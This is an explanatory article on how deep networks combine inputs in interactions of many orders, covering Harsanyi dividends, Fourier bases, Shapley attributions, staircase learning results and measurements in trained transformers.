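# Interactions among many inputs in deep networks, and the limits of explaining them with single-input and pairwise effects

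## What an interaction among inputs is and how its order is counted

In the study of neural networks, an interaction is an effect that several inputs have together on a network's output and that no sum of their separate effects can reproduce. For example, "never" and "fails" both sound negative alone, but together they make "Her acting never fails to impress" a compliment. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this sentence as their running example in *SPEX*, and find that hiding "never" from a language model that classifies film reviews changes its classification from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately attribute positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, and so miss that it comes from the pair.

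A deep neural network is a mathematical function built in many layers, with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by fitting the network to many examples. Reading them does not reveal which inputs the network combines. One way to find out is to change the input, observe the output, and describe the pattern of changes in terms of interactions. The tools for this come from cooperative game theory (the study of what coalitions of players can earn and how to share it), statistics, and the analysis of logical functions. Researchers in each field split up joint effects for their own reasons, so the same quantity can have several names, and in one case the same name is used for different quantities.

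### Masking and the masked output

The *input variables* are the units that an experimenter keeps or removes. The experimenter chooses what these units are, and they may be words, sentences, whole documents, patches of an image or columns of a table. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to training images and to internal components of a language model, since it requires only units that can be removed.

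A network usually cannot run with a hole in its input, so removing a variable means putting something uninformative in its place. This is *masking*, and the stand-in is the *baseline*: a special mask token for a word, say, or the average pixel value for an image patch. Write N for the set of all n input variables and S for any subset of them. The *masked output* v(S) is the number the network returns when only the inputs in S stay and the baseline replaces the rest. (Some papers, *SPEX* among them, let S name the masked inputs instead, which changes a few signs.)

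The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, it is often the logit, the raw score of a class before the network converts it into a probability. For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues measure how likely the model's original answer remains after part of the prompt is removed. This choice matters because the scale of the output, like the baseline, can create or remove interactions.

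A set of n inputs has 2^n subsets, each with its own masked output. A six-word sentence therefore has 64 masked outputs, and a twenty-word sentence has about a million. For a single example, every quantity defined from v below is a way of rewriting the table of these outputs.

### The Harsanyi dividend

Suppose we always keep the other four words of the review and mask or keep only "never" and "fails". Let the invented scores be 1 with both words masked, 0 with only "never" added back, −1 with only "fails" added back, and 4 with both. Adding "never" alone lowers the score by 1, and adding "fails" alone lowers it by 2. If the two effects added up, the full sentence would score −2. It scores 4 instead, and the difference of 6 is the pair's interaction.

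The *Harsanyi dividend*, which takes its name from the game theorist John Harsanyi, extends this subtraction to sets of any size:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. For a pair the formula reads v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which is the calculation just made. For a triple it starts from the output with all three present, subtracts the three outputs with two present, adds back the three with one present, and subtracts the output with none. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes the result as the irreducible effect of the set, left over after one subtracts whatever its smaller subsets already explain. The inverse is simpler still:

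v(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

So the output on any masked input is the sum of the dividends of all sets whose members are all unmasked, with the dividend of the empty set as the starting level. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that the dividend is the only assignment of numbers to sets with this property. Mathematicians call it the Möbius transform. It is also called the AND interaction because each dividend can be read as a logical rule that adds I(S) to the output if and only if every member of S is present.

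The *order* of an interaction is the number of inputs in its set. The interaction between "never" and "fails" has order two. A single input's dividend has order one and is usually called a main effect.

A positive dividend for a pair of inputs means that their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects (synergy), and a negative one means that it is smaller (redundancy). The sign is hard to guess by intuition. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, give latitude and longitude as a natural example of synergy, since it takes both to fix a location. But when Fumagalli and colleagues measured how much each feature contributes to the variation in a model's predictions of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude was negative, which they interpreted as redundancy.

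The dividend of S is computed with every input outside S held at the baseline. The dividend of two words in a 300-word review therefore describes what those words do in a text of two words and 298 masks. The definition is clean, but such a text is an unusual input for a language model.

### Averages over many maskings

The other common approach leaves nothing fixed. It writes v as a sum of parity functions, each of which depends only on whether the number of kept inputs in some set T is even or odd:

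v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all subsets T of N,

where |S∩T| counts the members of T that the masking keeps. The weight F(T) is the *Fourier coefficient* of T, and it equals the average of (−1)^|S∩T| v(S) over all 2^n maskings. A dividend of order two needs four masked outputs. A Fourier coefficient of order two needs all of them, because it asks how the pair matters on average while every other input comes and goes at random. In exchange the parity functions are orthogonal, which means that the squared coefficients (leaving out the empty set) add up to the variance of v across maskings. One can then say what share of the variance belongs to each order.

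Statisticians had a more general version long before anyone applied it to networks. The *functional ANOVA* (for analysis of variance) splits a function F of the actual input values x into a constant, functions of single inputs, functions of pairs, and so on:

f_S(x) = (average of F with the inputs in S held at their values) − Σ f_T(x), summed over all proper subsets T of S.

The decomposition depends on the distribution used to average over the absent inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three choices: the absent inputs can be fixed at one baseline value, follow their overall distribution in the data regardless of the inputs that stay, or follow their distribution given the inputs that stay. The variances of the pieces add up to the variance of F when the inputs are statistically independent, but not when they are correlated, as words and pixels are.

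The three constructions are closely related and differ in how they treat the inputs outside S. If the distribution puts all its weight on the baseline, the functional ANOVA piece for S, evaluated at the input under study, equals the dividend I(S), as Fumagalli and colleagues show. If the masking is instead treated as random, with each input kept independently with probability 1/2, the functional ANOVA of v is its Fourier expansion.

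*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) defines a pure interaction effect as variance that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can. By that definition, the product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction only if the two variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Suppose instead that each is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, so that the product is an AND. Its variance is 3/16, and the single variables account for 2/16, because knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2. Two thirds of the variance is therefore main effect. By contrast, the dividends of the same AND are zero for each single variable and one for the pair.

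### One neuron in two bases

Most units in a modern network compute a weighted sum of their inputs, subtract a threshold, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a unit has four inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 2. If s is the number of inputs present, the unit's output is max(0, s−2), which is 0 for up to two inputs, 1 for three, and 2 for all four.

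The neuron outputs 0 with one or two inputs, so every single input and every pair has a dividend of 0. With any three inputs it outputs 1, and the smaller sets account for none of that, so each of the four triples has a dividend of +1. With all four inputs it outputs 2, but the triples' dividends add up to 4, so the quadruple's dividend is −2.

The Fourier coefficient of a single input depends on its average effect across all maskings of the other three. The neuron's output averages 5/8 over the eight maskings that keep the input and 1/8 over the eight that remove it, so the input matters a good deal on average, though it does nothing alone. Its coefficient is −1/4, which is half the difference between those averages, with a minus sign because the convention assigns −1 to a kept input. The same averaging gives the coefficients for larger sets.

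| Order | Number of sets | Dividend of each set | Fourier coefficient of each set | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −1/4 | 70% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1/8 | 26% |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/8 | 4% |

The neuron consists entirely of third- and fourth-order interactions when measured by its dividends, but when measured by its Fourier coefficients it is mostly a first-order function with some pairwise correction. The triples carry the whole positive effect in the dividends, yet their Fourier coefficients are zero. Both columns reproduce all sixteen outputs exactly, so we can't say how high-order the function is without first choosing a basis, the set of elementary functions into which we split it.

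Butler and colleagues give a formula for converting one column into the other, in which the dividend of a set T is (−2)^|T| times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of T and of every set that contains it. For a single input of the neuron, that sum is −1/4 from the input itself, plus 3/8 from the three pairs it belongs to, plus nothing from the triples, minus 1/8 from the quadruple, which totals zero. The input does have an effect on average, but when all the other inputs are missing, the higher-order terms cancel it exactly.

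Geneticists met the same problem earlier, with mutations instead of words. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, compare the two bases on measurements of how tightly a protein binds its partner, with all eight combinations of three mutations. One of the mutations changes the binding energy by 2.22 kilocalories per mole relative to the unmutated protein, but by −0.41 when averaged over all backgrounds. It weakens binding in the natural protein but slightly strengthens it on average, because its effect changes sign once other mutations are present. Poelwijk and colleagues prefer the average for describing what a mutation does in general, and the single reference for studying one particular protein. Something similar seems right for networks. The dividend is suited to asking what a few words would do with everything else blanked out, and the Fourier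 coefficient is suited to asking what they do when words go missing at random.

Other bases change the orders again. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses OR interactions alongside AND interactions. An OR interaction contributes when at least one input in its set is present. An OR over four inputs is a single interaction of order four in this system, but written in dividends it becomes fifteen interactions, one for every non-empty subset, with alternating signs.

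The highest order of interaction, however, does not depend on the basis. In *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) prove this for rules by which the parts of a network influence one another. The highest order such a rule needs is the same however one splits it into a sum of terms. The neuron is an example, since both columns end in a nonzero entry for the quadruple, but that entry is the largest dividend in one column and a twenty-third of the variance in the other. Knowing the highest order probably reveals very little about a trained network, because a function with that many real-valued weights will almost always have some interaction, however small, among all its inputs. People want to know how much each order contributes, and that does depend on the basis.

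### Attributions and additive models

Few people want to read a table of 2^n coefficients. An *attribution* shrinks it to one number per input, which stands for that input's contribution to one particular output. The most widely used attribution, the *Shapley value*, imagines adding the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when input i arrives, and averages this over all possible orders of arrival. In terms of dividends it takes a compact form:

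φ(i) = Σ I(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

The members of a set share its dividend equally. Each of the neuron's four inputs therefore gets 1/3 from each of the three triples it belongs to and −2/4 from the set of all four, for a total of 1/2. In the invented review, "never" gets −1 + 3 = 2 and "fails" gets −2 + 3 = 1, so both words end up with positive values even though each lowers the score when it appears without the other.

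A real sentiment model behaved in much the same way when Fumagalli and colleagues gave it the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" alone lowered the sentiment score, yet its Shapley value was positive. Scores for pairs showed that this came from strong positive interactions of "but" with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

An *additive model* restricts the function itself, whereas an attribution restricts only the summary. Its basic form is a constant plus a separate function of each input. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes extensions that add a function for every pair of inputs, or for every group up to some size k. The restriction makes the model easier to read, because a person can view a function of one input as a curve and a function of two as a heat map. Pictures stop helping when a function has three or more inputs.

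An additive model fitted to the masked outputs of a non-additive network can also serve as an explanation of that network. *Faithfulness* measures how well the model predicts the network's output on masked inputs. The usual scale is R squared, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. Fitted to all sixteen outputs of the neuron, an additive model with single inputs reaches 0.70 and one that also includes pairs reaches 0.96, which are the variance shares from the table. Keeping the neuron's dividends up to order two and dropping the rest also gives a model that stops at pairs, but it predicts zero everywhere and has an R squared of −0.39.

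### Order and context size

Part of the literature uses the word "order" for something else. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, study what they call multi-order interactions, but the interacting set always has two members. They take a pair of inputs i and j, keep a further set C of other inputs present, and compute

v(C∪{i,j}) − v(C∪{i}) − v(C∪{j}) + v(C).

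This is the usual subtraction for a pair, computed with the inputs in C present instead of with all other inputs absent. They then average over all sets C with exactly m members, and call m the order. A better name for m is *context size*. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) still call it "order" in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, and illustrate low, middle and high order with 2, 10 and 20 other image patches visible.

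The neuron shows how much the two notions can differ. A pair's dividend is zero, and so is its joint effect when no other input is present. The joint effect is 1 when one other input is present, because the pair then completes a triple, and zero when both other inputs are present. The dividends for orders 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 1 and −2.

The effect of a pair in a context C equals the sum of the dividends of all sets made up of the pair and any members of C. In a context of size m, the effect therefore combines interactions of every order from 2 to m+2. It can be small because these interactions are absent or because positive and negative ones cancel. Deng and colleagues report that networks encode "middle-order" interactions only weakly, but this result concerns pairs of patches in half-masked images. It does not show that interactions among an intermediate number of patches are weak.

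Other usages are less troublesome. Zhang and colleagues define order as the size of the set, but they also use "average k-order output" to mean the average of v over all maskings that keep exactly k inputs. Kang and colleagues call the size of the set its degree.

### Three questions about interactions in trained networks

Researchers ask whether networks use interactions of many inputs at all and, if so, how many of the exponentially many possible ones are appreciably large. A function with few such interactions in a chosen basis is *sparse* in that basis. Zhang and colleagues find sparse AND and OR interactions in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes, which suggests that the table of 2^n numbers often has a short description.

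Finding an interaction in a network is weak evidence for one in the world, because the network may not have learned it from regularities in its data. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on random targets unrelated to the inputs, and the trained networks still contained interactions. Other interactions may come from the masking procedure.

Explanations that stop at single inputs or pairs can miss interactions among three or more inputs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) works out an extreme case, the parity of three random bits. The parity depends on all three bits, and knowing any two does not help predict it. Some standard pairwise scores give every pair exactly zero. Others spread the effect of the triple over the pairs, as scores of plus or minus a quarter. A reader could not work out from either set of pair scores that the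 effect belongs to three inputs at once.

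## Why networks compute interactions of many orders

A network that only adds up its inputs has no interactions. Let m_i be 1 for a kept input and 0 for a masked one. Each unit in a linear layer then outputs c + Σ w_i m_i, where w_i is the change from restoring input i. No term contains more than one input, so every dividend above order one is zero. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because the output is still a constant plus a weighted sum of the m_i.

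Interactions come from the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its sum. If the activation squares the sum, the result contains the term 2w_i w_j m_i m_j for every pair of inputs, so the pair's dividend is 2w_i w_j, and no term involves three inputs. The next layer can add these units in any proportions, which changes the pairwise terms but creates no higher-order ones. If it then squares the total, a product of two pairs can involve four inputs. Each further squaring doubles the limit, so L squarings can produce interactions up to order 2^L, and ten would be enough for a joint effect of 1,024 inputs.

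Most practical networks use activations that are not polynomials, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, as in the four-input neuron. A single layer of ReLU units can produce terms of every order. The dividend of k inputs is a k-th difference of the activation function (a difference of differences, and so on k times). For a polynomial, these differences are zero once k exceeds its degree. For the ReLU, they can be nonzero for any k, as long as the inputs can move the sum across the threshold. If the sum stays on one side of the threshold for a given example, the unit is linear for that example.

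A ReLU unit with ten inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 5 is a wider version of the four-input neuron. Its dividends are zero up to order five, and then 1, −5, 15, −35 and 70 for orders six to ten, although its output never exceeds 5. In the Fourier basis, as with the smaller neuron, single inputs and pairs account for 96% of the variance. This difference matters because nearly all the theory about networks' bias toward low orders uses Fourier coefficients, usually for uniformly distributed bit strings. A network can be strongly biased toward low orders in that sense and still have very large high-order dividends.

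### A transformer with a known highest order

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built a network whose depth exactly determines its highest order of interaction. The network is a simplified transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position. In each layer, a step called attention replaces each vector with a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions. The weights ordinarily depend on the tokens, but Rende and colleagues used *factored attention*, in which the weights depend only on the positions. The weights are therefore the same for every text, which makes a factored layer linear. The network also has a squaring step between layers and a skip connection, which carries a layer's input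 past the layer and adds it to the output.

The network's task is to predict one hidden token from the visible ones. Suppose for simplicity that each token is a single number x_j. Let B_j be the weight that the last layer gives to position j, and A_jk the weights of the first layer. With two layers the prediction is

y = Σ_j B_j x_j + Σ_j B_j (Σ_k A_jk x_k)².

The first sum comes through the skip connection and contains no interactions. Expanding the square in the second sum gives a term x_k x_l for every two positions k and l, with the coefficient Σ_j B_j A_jk A_jl. The two layers together therefore set a coefficient for each pair of visible tokens. For real tokens, matrices replace the numbers in this formula, but the counting is the same.

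Rende and colleagues call this a three-body interaction because they also count the hidden token, which is one of the variables in the network's probability distribution over whole sentences. A stack of n layers contains n−1 squarings, so it can multiply up to 2^(n−1) visible tokens together and produce interactions up to order 2^(n−1)+1. The highest order is therefore 2, 3, 5 and 9 for one to four layers, and 33 for six. Someone who masks visible tokens and measures the change in the prediction would find a highest order of 2^(n−1), because this method doesn't count the hidden token.

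The formula limits which orders of interaction can occur, but a network cannot necessarily compute every interaction of an allowed order. For sequences of 20 tokens, the two-layer network has 8,000 three-body coefficients (one for each choice of hidden position and two others) but only 800 attention weights to set them, so it cannot produce most combinations of coefficients.

An ordinary transformer has no such cap. It computes its attention weights by passing products of token vectors through an exponential, which is not a polynomial, so even one layer can contain terms of any order. This is not always useful. In earlier work, Rende and colleagues found that a single ordinary attention layer is hard to fit to data that has only pairwise interactions, although a single factored layer fits such data exactly.

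### Random weights and low orders

Although a network can compute interactions of every order, one with random weights usually computes a simpler function than one picked at random. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 2^128 functions from seven bits to one, and the network can express almost all of them. But in samples of up to ten billion weight settings, some functions came up far more often than others, and the frequent ones all had output tables that compress well. When Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with ten thousand draws, more than a tenth of the draws gave the same function.

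A function with a short description can still have high order. The parity of all seven bits, for example, takes one line to describe and has the highest order possible. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the outputs of the frequent functions tend to change little when the input changes. That property is more closely related to order, but Yang and Salman frame the question in terms of order itself.

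Yang and Salman used the fact that a very wide random network behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For binary inputs, such a draw is a weighted sum of parity functions, and the typical size of each coefficient depends only on how many inputs are in its parity function. This let them calculate how much of the variation belongs to each order. For the ReLU network above, with typical settings, the constant function accounts for more than 80% of the variation, so the network gives almost the same output for every input.

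With an S-shaped activation (the error function) in place of the ReLU, the result depends on weight size and depth. With small weights and few layers, most of the variation is in single inputs. With large weights and 32 layers, all coefficients of odd order have the same typical size, and those of even order are zero because the activation is symmetric. Seven inputs form 7 sets of one, 35 sets of three and 21 sets of five, so this network has only 11% of its variation at order one, 55% at order three and 33% at order five, and the preference for low orders is gone. For all fully connected networks, Yang and Salman proved only that the typical coefficient does not grow from order one to three to five, or from zero to two to four. A higher order can still have more of the variation if it has more sets of inputs.

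Kang and colleagues cite both papers as part of their justification for treating the masked outputs of deep networks as sparse and low-order. I would give the papers little weight as evidence about trained language models, because they mainly concern random weights and binary inputs, and Yang and Salman mainly argue that the tendency is not universal. Later work is consistent with this. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that common architectures prefer slowly varying functions even before training, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the preference to design choices, above all the activation function.

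Yang and Salman also trained ReLU networks of different depths to reproduce polynomials in 128 binary inputs. The best depth increased with the order of the polynomial, but adding layers beyond that depth made the result worse. They also found an optimal depth on two standard image datasets. Although a deeper polynomial network can express higher orders, adding depth does not make high orders steadily easier to learn.

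### Sensitivity in transformers

For transformers the usual measure is *average sensitivity*. If inputs and outputs are bits, this is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is tied to order by the formula

average sensitivity = Σ |S| F(S)², summed over all sets S.

When a function's outputs are +1 and −1, its squared coefficients add up to 1, so its average sensitivity is the average order of its interactions, weighted by their squared coefficients. Average sensitivity is n for the parity of n bits, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

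Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why transformers have trouble with the high end of this scale. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit in a sequence of n bits moves the average by only about 1/n. For the output to depend on every bit, the network has to magnify these small differences. It can do this through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, because dividing by a number close to zero makes small differences large. But then a slight change to the network's weights greatly changes the divisor, and therefore the output. Hahn and Rofin prove that when average sensitivity grows in proportion to n, even a very small random change to the weights alters the output substantially on long enough inputs. Such solutions occupy little of the space of possible weights, which makes them hard to find by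 chance or by training.

They then trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those for majority, the average, and copying the first bit were far less fragile and barely changed with length. In another experiment, they trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions and used it to predict the remaining outputs. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and training on fewer examples lowered it further. So when several functions fit the training data, the transformer tends to learn one with lower-order interactions.

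Transformers also favour low sensitivity before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared random networks and found that even twelve-layer transformers favour low sensitivity much more than single-layer recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. Vasudeva and colleagues extended the idea beyond binary functions and, according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), found that lower sensitivity goes together with greater robustness and less fragile solutions.

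Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long inputs, and it describes the set of solutions rather than the course of training. More importantly, it is evidence against interactions whose order grows with the length of the text. The parity of three particular bits has an average sensitivity of 3 however long the input is, and transformers learn such functions well. The theorem therefore doesn't make an interaction among five words of a 300-word review unlikely.

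Writing out intermediate results can also get around the obstacle. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down the running parity after each bit. Each step then involves only two bits, the new one and the previous parity, and the solutions showed little fragility even at lengths around 300. A language model can compute a function of very high order in the same way, through steps of order two.

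### Staircases and bare parities

Gradient descent trains a network by changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Whether the network learns a high-order term depends on how large the gradient is at the start of training, which one can calculate for a single hidden unit.

Let the inputs be d bits coded as +1 and −1, and let the target be the parity x₁x₂x₃. The gradient on a hidden unit's third weight is proportional to the average of the product of x₁x₂ and the activation's slope. For small weights and a smooth activation, this average is roughly proportional to w₁w₂. Initial weights are usually random and about 1/√d in size, so the gradient is around 1/d. For a parity of k bits, the gradient scales with a product of k−1 small weights, which is about d^(−(k−1)/2). *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives the same rate.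 With 100 inputs and a parity of four bits, the gradient is about a thousandth of what it would be if the target were a single input.

If the target is instead x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the term x₁ pulls on w₁ at full strength, whatever the other weights are. The pull of x₁x₂ on w₂ is proportional to w₁, so it grows as w₁ does. Once w₁ and w₂ are both large, x₁x₂x₃ can pull on w₃. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, call such a target a *staircase*. They trained a five-layer ReLU network with 30 inputs on a ten-step staircase and, separately, with the same settings, on its last term alone, which is the parity of ten bits. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, and the Fourier coefficients of its output appeared one after another from low order to high. It made no progress when trained on the parity alone.

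The network that fails to learn parity is still able to represent it. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that one hidden layer of k+1 ReLU units computes the parity of k bits exactly. This is possible because parity depends only on how many bits are on, and ReLUs with different thresholds can be combined into a function that alternates between 0 and 1 as that count rises. They also prove that gradient descent with a little random noise, starting from ordinary random weights, needs exponentially many steps in k.

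Their proof relies on the same weak pull. For a ReLU unit, the pull is essentially a high-order Fourier coefficient of the unit's on-off pattern. For a parity of k bits and random weights, the square of that coefficient averages less than 6e^(−k/4). For 100 bits, this average is below one in ten billion, so the noise is much larger than the signal and the weights move at random. For ten bits, the bound is too loose to be useful, though training still fails in that experiment. A unit with equal weights on all the relevant bits would have a much larger coefficient, so good starting points exist, but random initial weights are almost never close to one.

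Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, showed that the terms of a staircase can skip orders as long as each term adds at most one new input. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has no pairs or triples, but it counts as a staircase because the single terms already introduce all four inputs. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not count, because its last term adds two new inputs at once.

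Their 2023 paper measures this with a number called the *leap*, which is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are arranged in the most favourable sequence. With d inputs, the number of training steps should grow as d^(leap−1), or as d if the leap is one. For 100 inputs, a leap of four means roughly a million steps, compared with a hundred for a staircase, up to constant factors. In one run, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a target with terms of order 1, 5, 9 and 14. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned the next term. The general rule is still a conjecture; their proof covers two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on a particular class of functions.

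A network can learn a high-order interaction fairly easily if the data also contain simpler effects of the same inputs. Language probably contains many such simpler effects. For example, "never" and "fails" each carry some sentiment on their own, so training can make the network respond to both words before it has learned what they mean together.

Some evidence from trained models fits this picture. Butler and colleagues examined the largest Fourier coefficients of a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning model, on 20 examples each. For each interaction, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the remaining set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time. Single-input effects can inflate this figure, because removing the only member leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. A model dominated by single inputs therefore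 scores high automatically. Finding the smaller sets in a finished network also does not show that training used them as steps.

### Rising orders during training

Rende and colleagues studied the training process. They began with artificial data whose interaction order they knew. Each sequence had 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten and was drawn from a distribution in which tokens interact only in groups of four. They trained factored transformers with one, two and three layers on 25,600 of these sequences. They also computed the lowest error a model could reach using interactions among at most two tokens, and among at most three.

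The single layer stopped improving at the two-body limit and the two-layer network at the three-body limit. The three-layer network, deep enough for order five, reached the full four-body solution. Its error levelled off at the two-body limit, then at the three-body limit, before falling to the minimum.

The layers also changed at different times, although training updated all of them at every step. The last layer changed first, during the two-body plateau, followed by the middle layer, and the first layer changed only near the end. The two-layer formula shows why. The skip connection lets the last layer's weights B_j multiply the tokens directly, so they have a nonzero gradient from the start. The first layer's weights appear only inside the square, and their gradient is proportional to both B_j and their own current size, so at zero they do not change at all. Rende and colleagues show in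 a simplified case that if the data have only pairwise structure (Gaussian data, for example), training does not push the first layer's weights away from zero, and a slight penalty on large weights returns them there. Three-way correlations in the data can make zero unstable, and the first layer's weights then begin to grow.

Nobody knows the true distribution of real text, so Rende and colleagues used models to make rewritten versions of it, which they call clones. They trained factored transformers with two, four and six layers on the original text, which limthe models to interactions of up to order 3, 9 and 33, respectively. For *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, they went through each of 620 test passages 20 times, repeatedly hiding a token and letting the factored transformer propose a replacement. The three-body clone is jumbled, with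 text like "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". A clone made with an ordinary four-layer transformer reads almost normally.

The main experiment trained a standard BERT-type transformer, which predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, on the original text and tested it on the clones during training. On *WikiText-103*, a large set of Wikipedia articles, the error was about the same on all clones for about the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The error on the low-order clones stopped improving after about 60 epochs, but the error on the high-order clones kept falling until the end.

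On *TinyStories*, the error curves for the clones stayed together until about step 6,000. After step 10,000 the error on the three-body clone hardly changed. The error on the nine-body clone fell until about step 30,000 and then levelled off, while on the 33-body clone it was still falling at step 100,000. A two-layer GPT-style transformer, which predicts the next token as chatbots do, showed the same pattern faster, with its error on the low-order clones levelling off within 500 steps.

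I find the artificial experiment convincing and the clone experiment suggestive. A clone's label gives the highest order of interaction its generator could express, and nothing shows that the six-layer generator used interactions anywhere near order 33. A deeper generator also fits the text better overall, so a transformer that keeps getting better at English may keep improving on its clone simply because the clone is closer to real English. Rende and colleagues identify the sampling as the weakest part of the clone experiment, since traces of the original passages may survive in the clones.

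### Evidence from larger and newer models

The evidence for larger language models mostly covers the lowest orders. Belrose and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. As Rende and colleagues summarise it, these models first match the frequencies of single tokens and then those of neighbouring pairs. Testing higher orders soon takes too much computation because the number of possible token combinations grows so fast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets the same work as showing that language models learn low-order token interactions early and more complex structure later. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites Chang and Bergen (2025), who found a part of the network that forms early in training and predicts each token from the one before it.

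*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same pattern in image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures. These models learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* also raises an objection I think is good. Perhaps networks simply learn frequent patterns first, and the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be low-order. The staircase results show that low-order patterns have an advantage even when all inputs are equally likely, but the two explanations are hard to separate in real text.

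Two other findings show the limits of this preference. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers only on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous three. When given a new sequence in which each symbol depended only on the previous one, they still predicted from the last three. A network has no low-order method to fall back on if its training data never required one. By contrast, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent experiments in which transformers prefer simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn the right one on suitably constructed noisy data.

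The architecture therefore does little to determine which orders of interaction a trained network uses. An ordinary transformer has all of them available before training. Random weights usually favour the low orders, and training adds higher ones most easily where the data contain simpler effects of the same inputs. Two networks with the same architecture can learn quite different interactions from different data, so the only way to find out which interactions a network has is to measure them.

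## Few strong interactions among many possible ones

Most attempts to measure every interaction in a trained network come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The group's central claim is that a network's output on a given input depends on a few dozen strong interactions, while the hundreds or thousands of other possible ones are close to zero. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) reported in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate most of the networks they tried. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave conditions under which only a few interactions can be strong. Zhang and colleagues published a broader test and a second proof in August 2026.

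### AND terms and OR terms

Dividends work well for words that produce a meaning only together, as in "raining cats and dogs", but badly for redundant words. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the score falls by 1 if one or both adjectives are present. Describing this with dividends takes three numbers, −1 for each word and +1 for the pair to undo the double counting. An OR term describes it with one number, −1.

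The number of AND terms needed to express an OR grows quickly with the number of inputs. An OR of five words takes 31, each with weight +1 or −1, so a simple redundancy looks like dozens of interactions of orders one to five. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of the sky in a photograph, which a network may recognise from any of many blue patches.

The AND-OR model adds up terms of both types:

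h(S) = b + Σ I_and(T) over all T inside S + Σ I_or(T) over all T that share an input with S.

The AND weights are the dividends of one part of the output, v_and. The OR weights come from the other part, v_or, through a similar formula:

I_or(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v_or(N∖L), summed over all subsets L of T,

where N∖L means that only the inputs in L are masked. This is the dividend formula with keeping and masking exchanged. The AND weight of two words describes their effect in an otherwise blank text, whereas the OR weight describes what happens when they disappear from an otherwise complete one.

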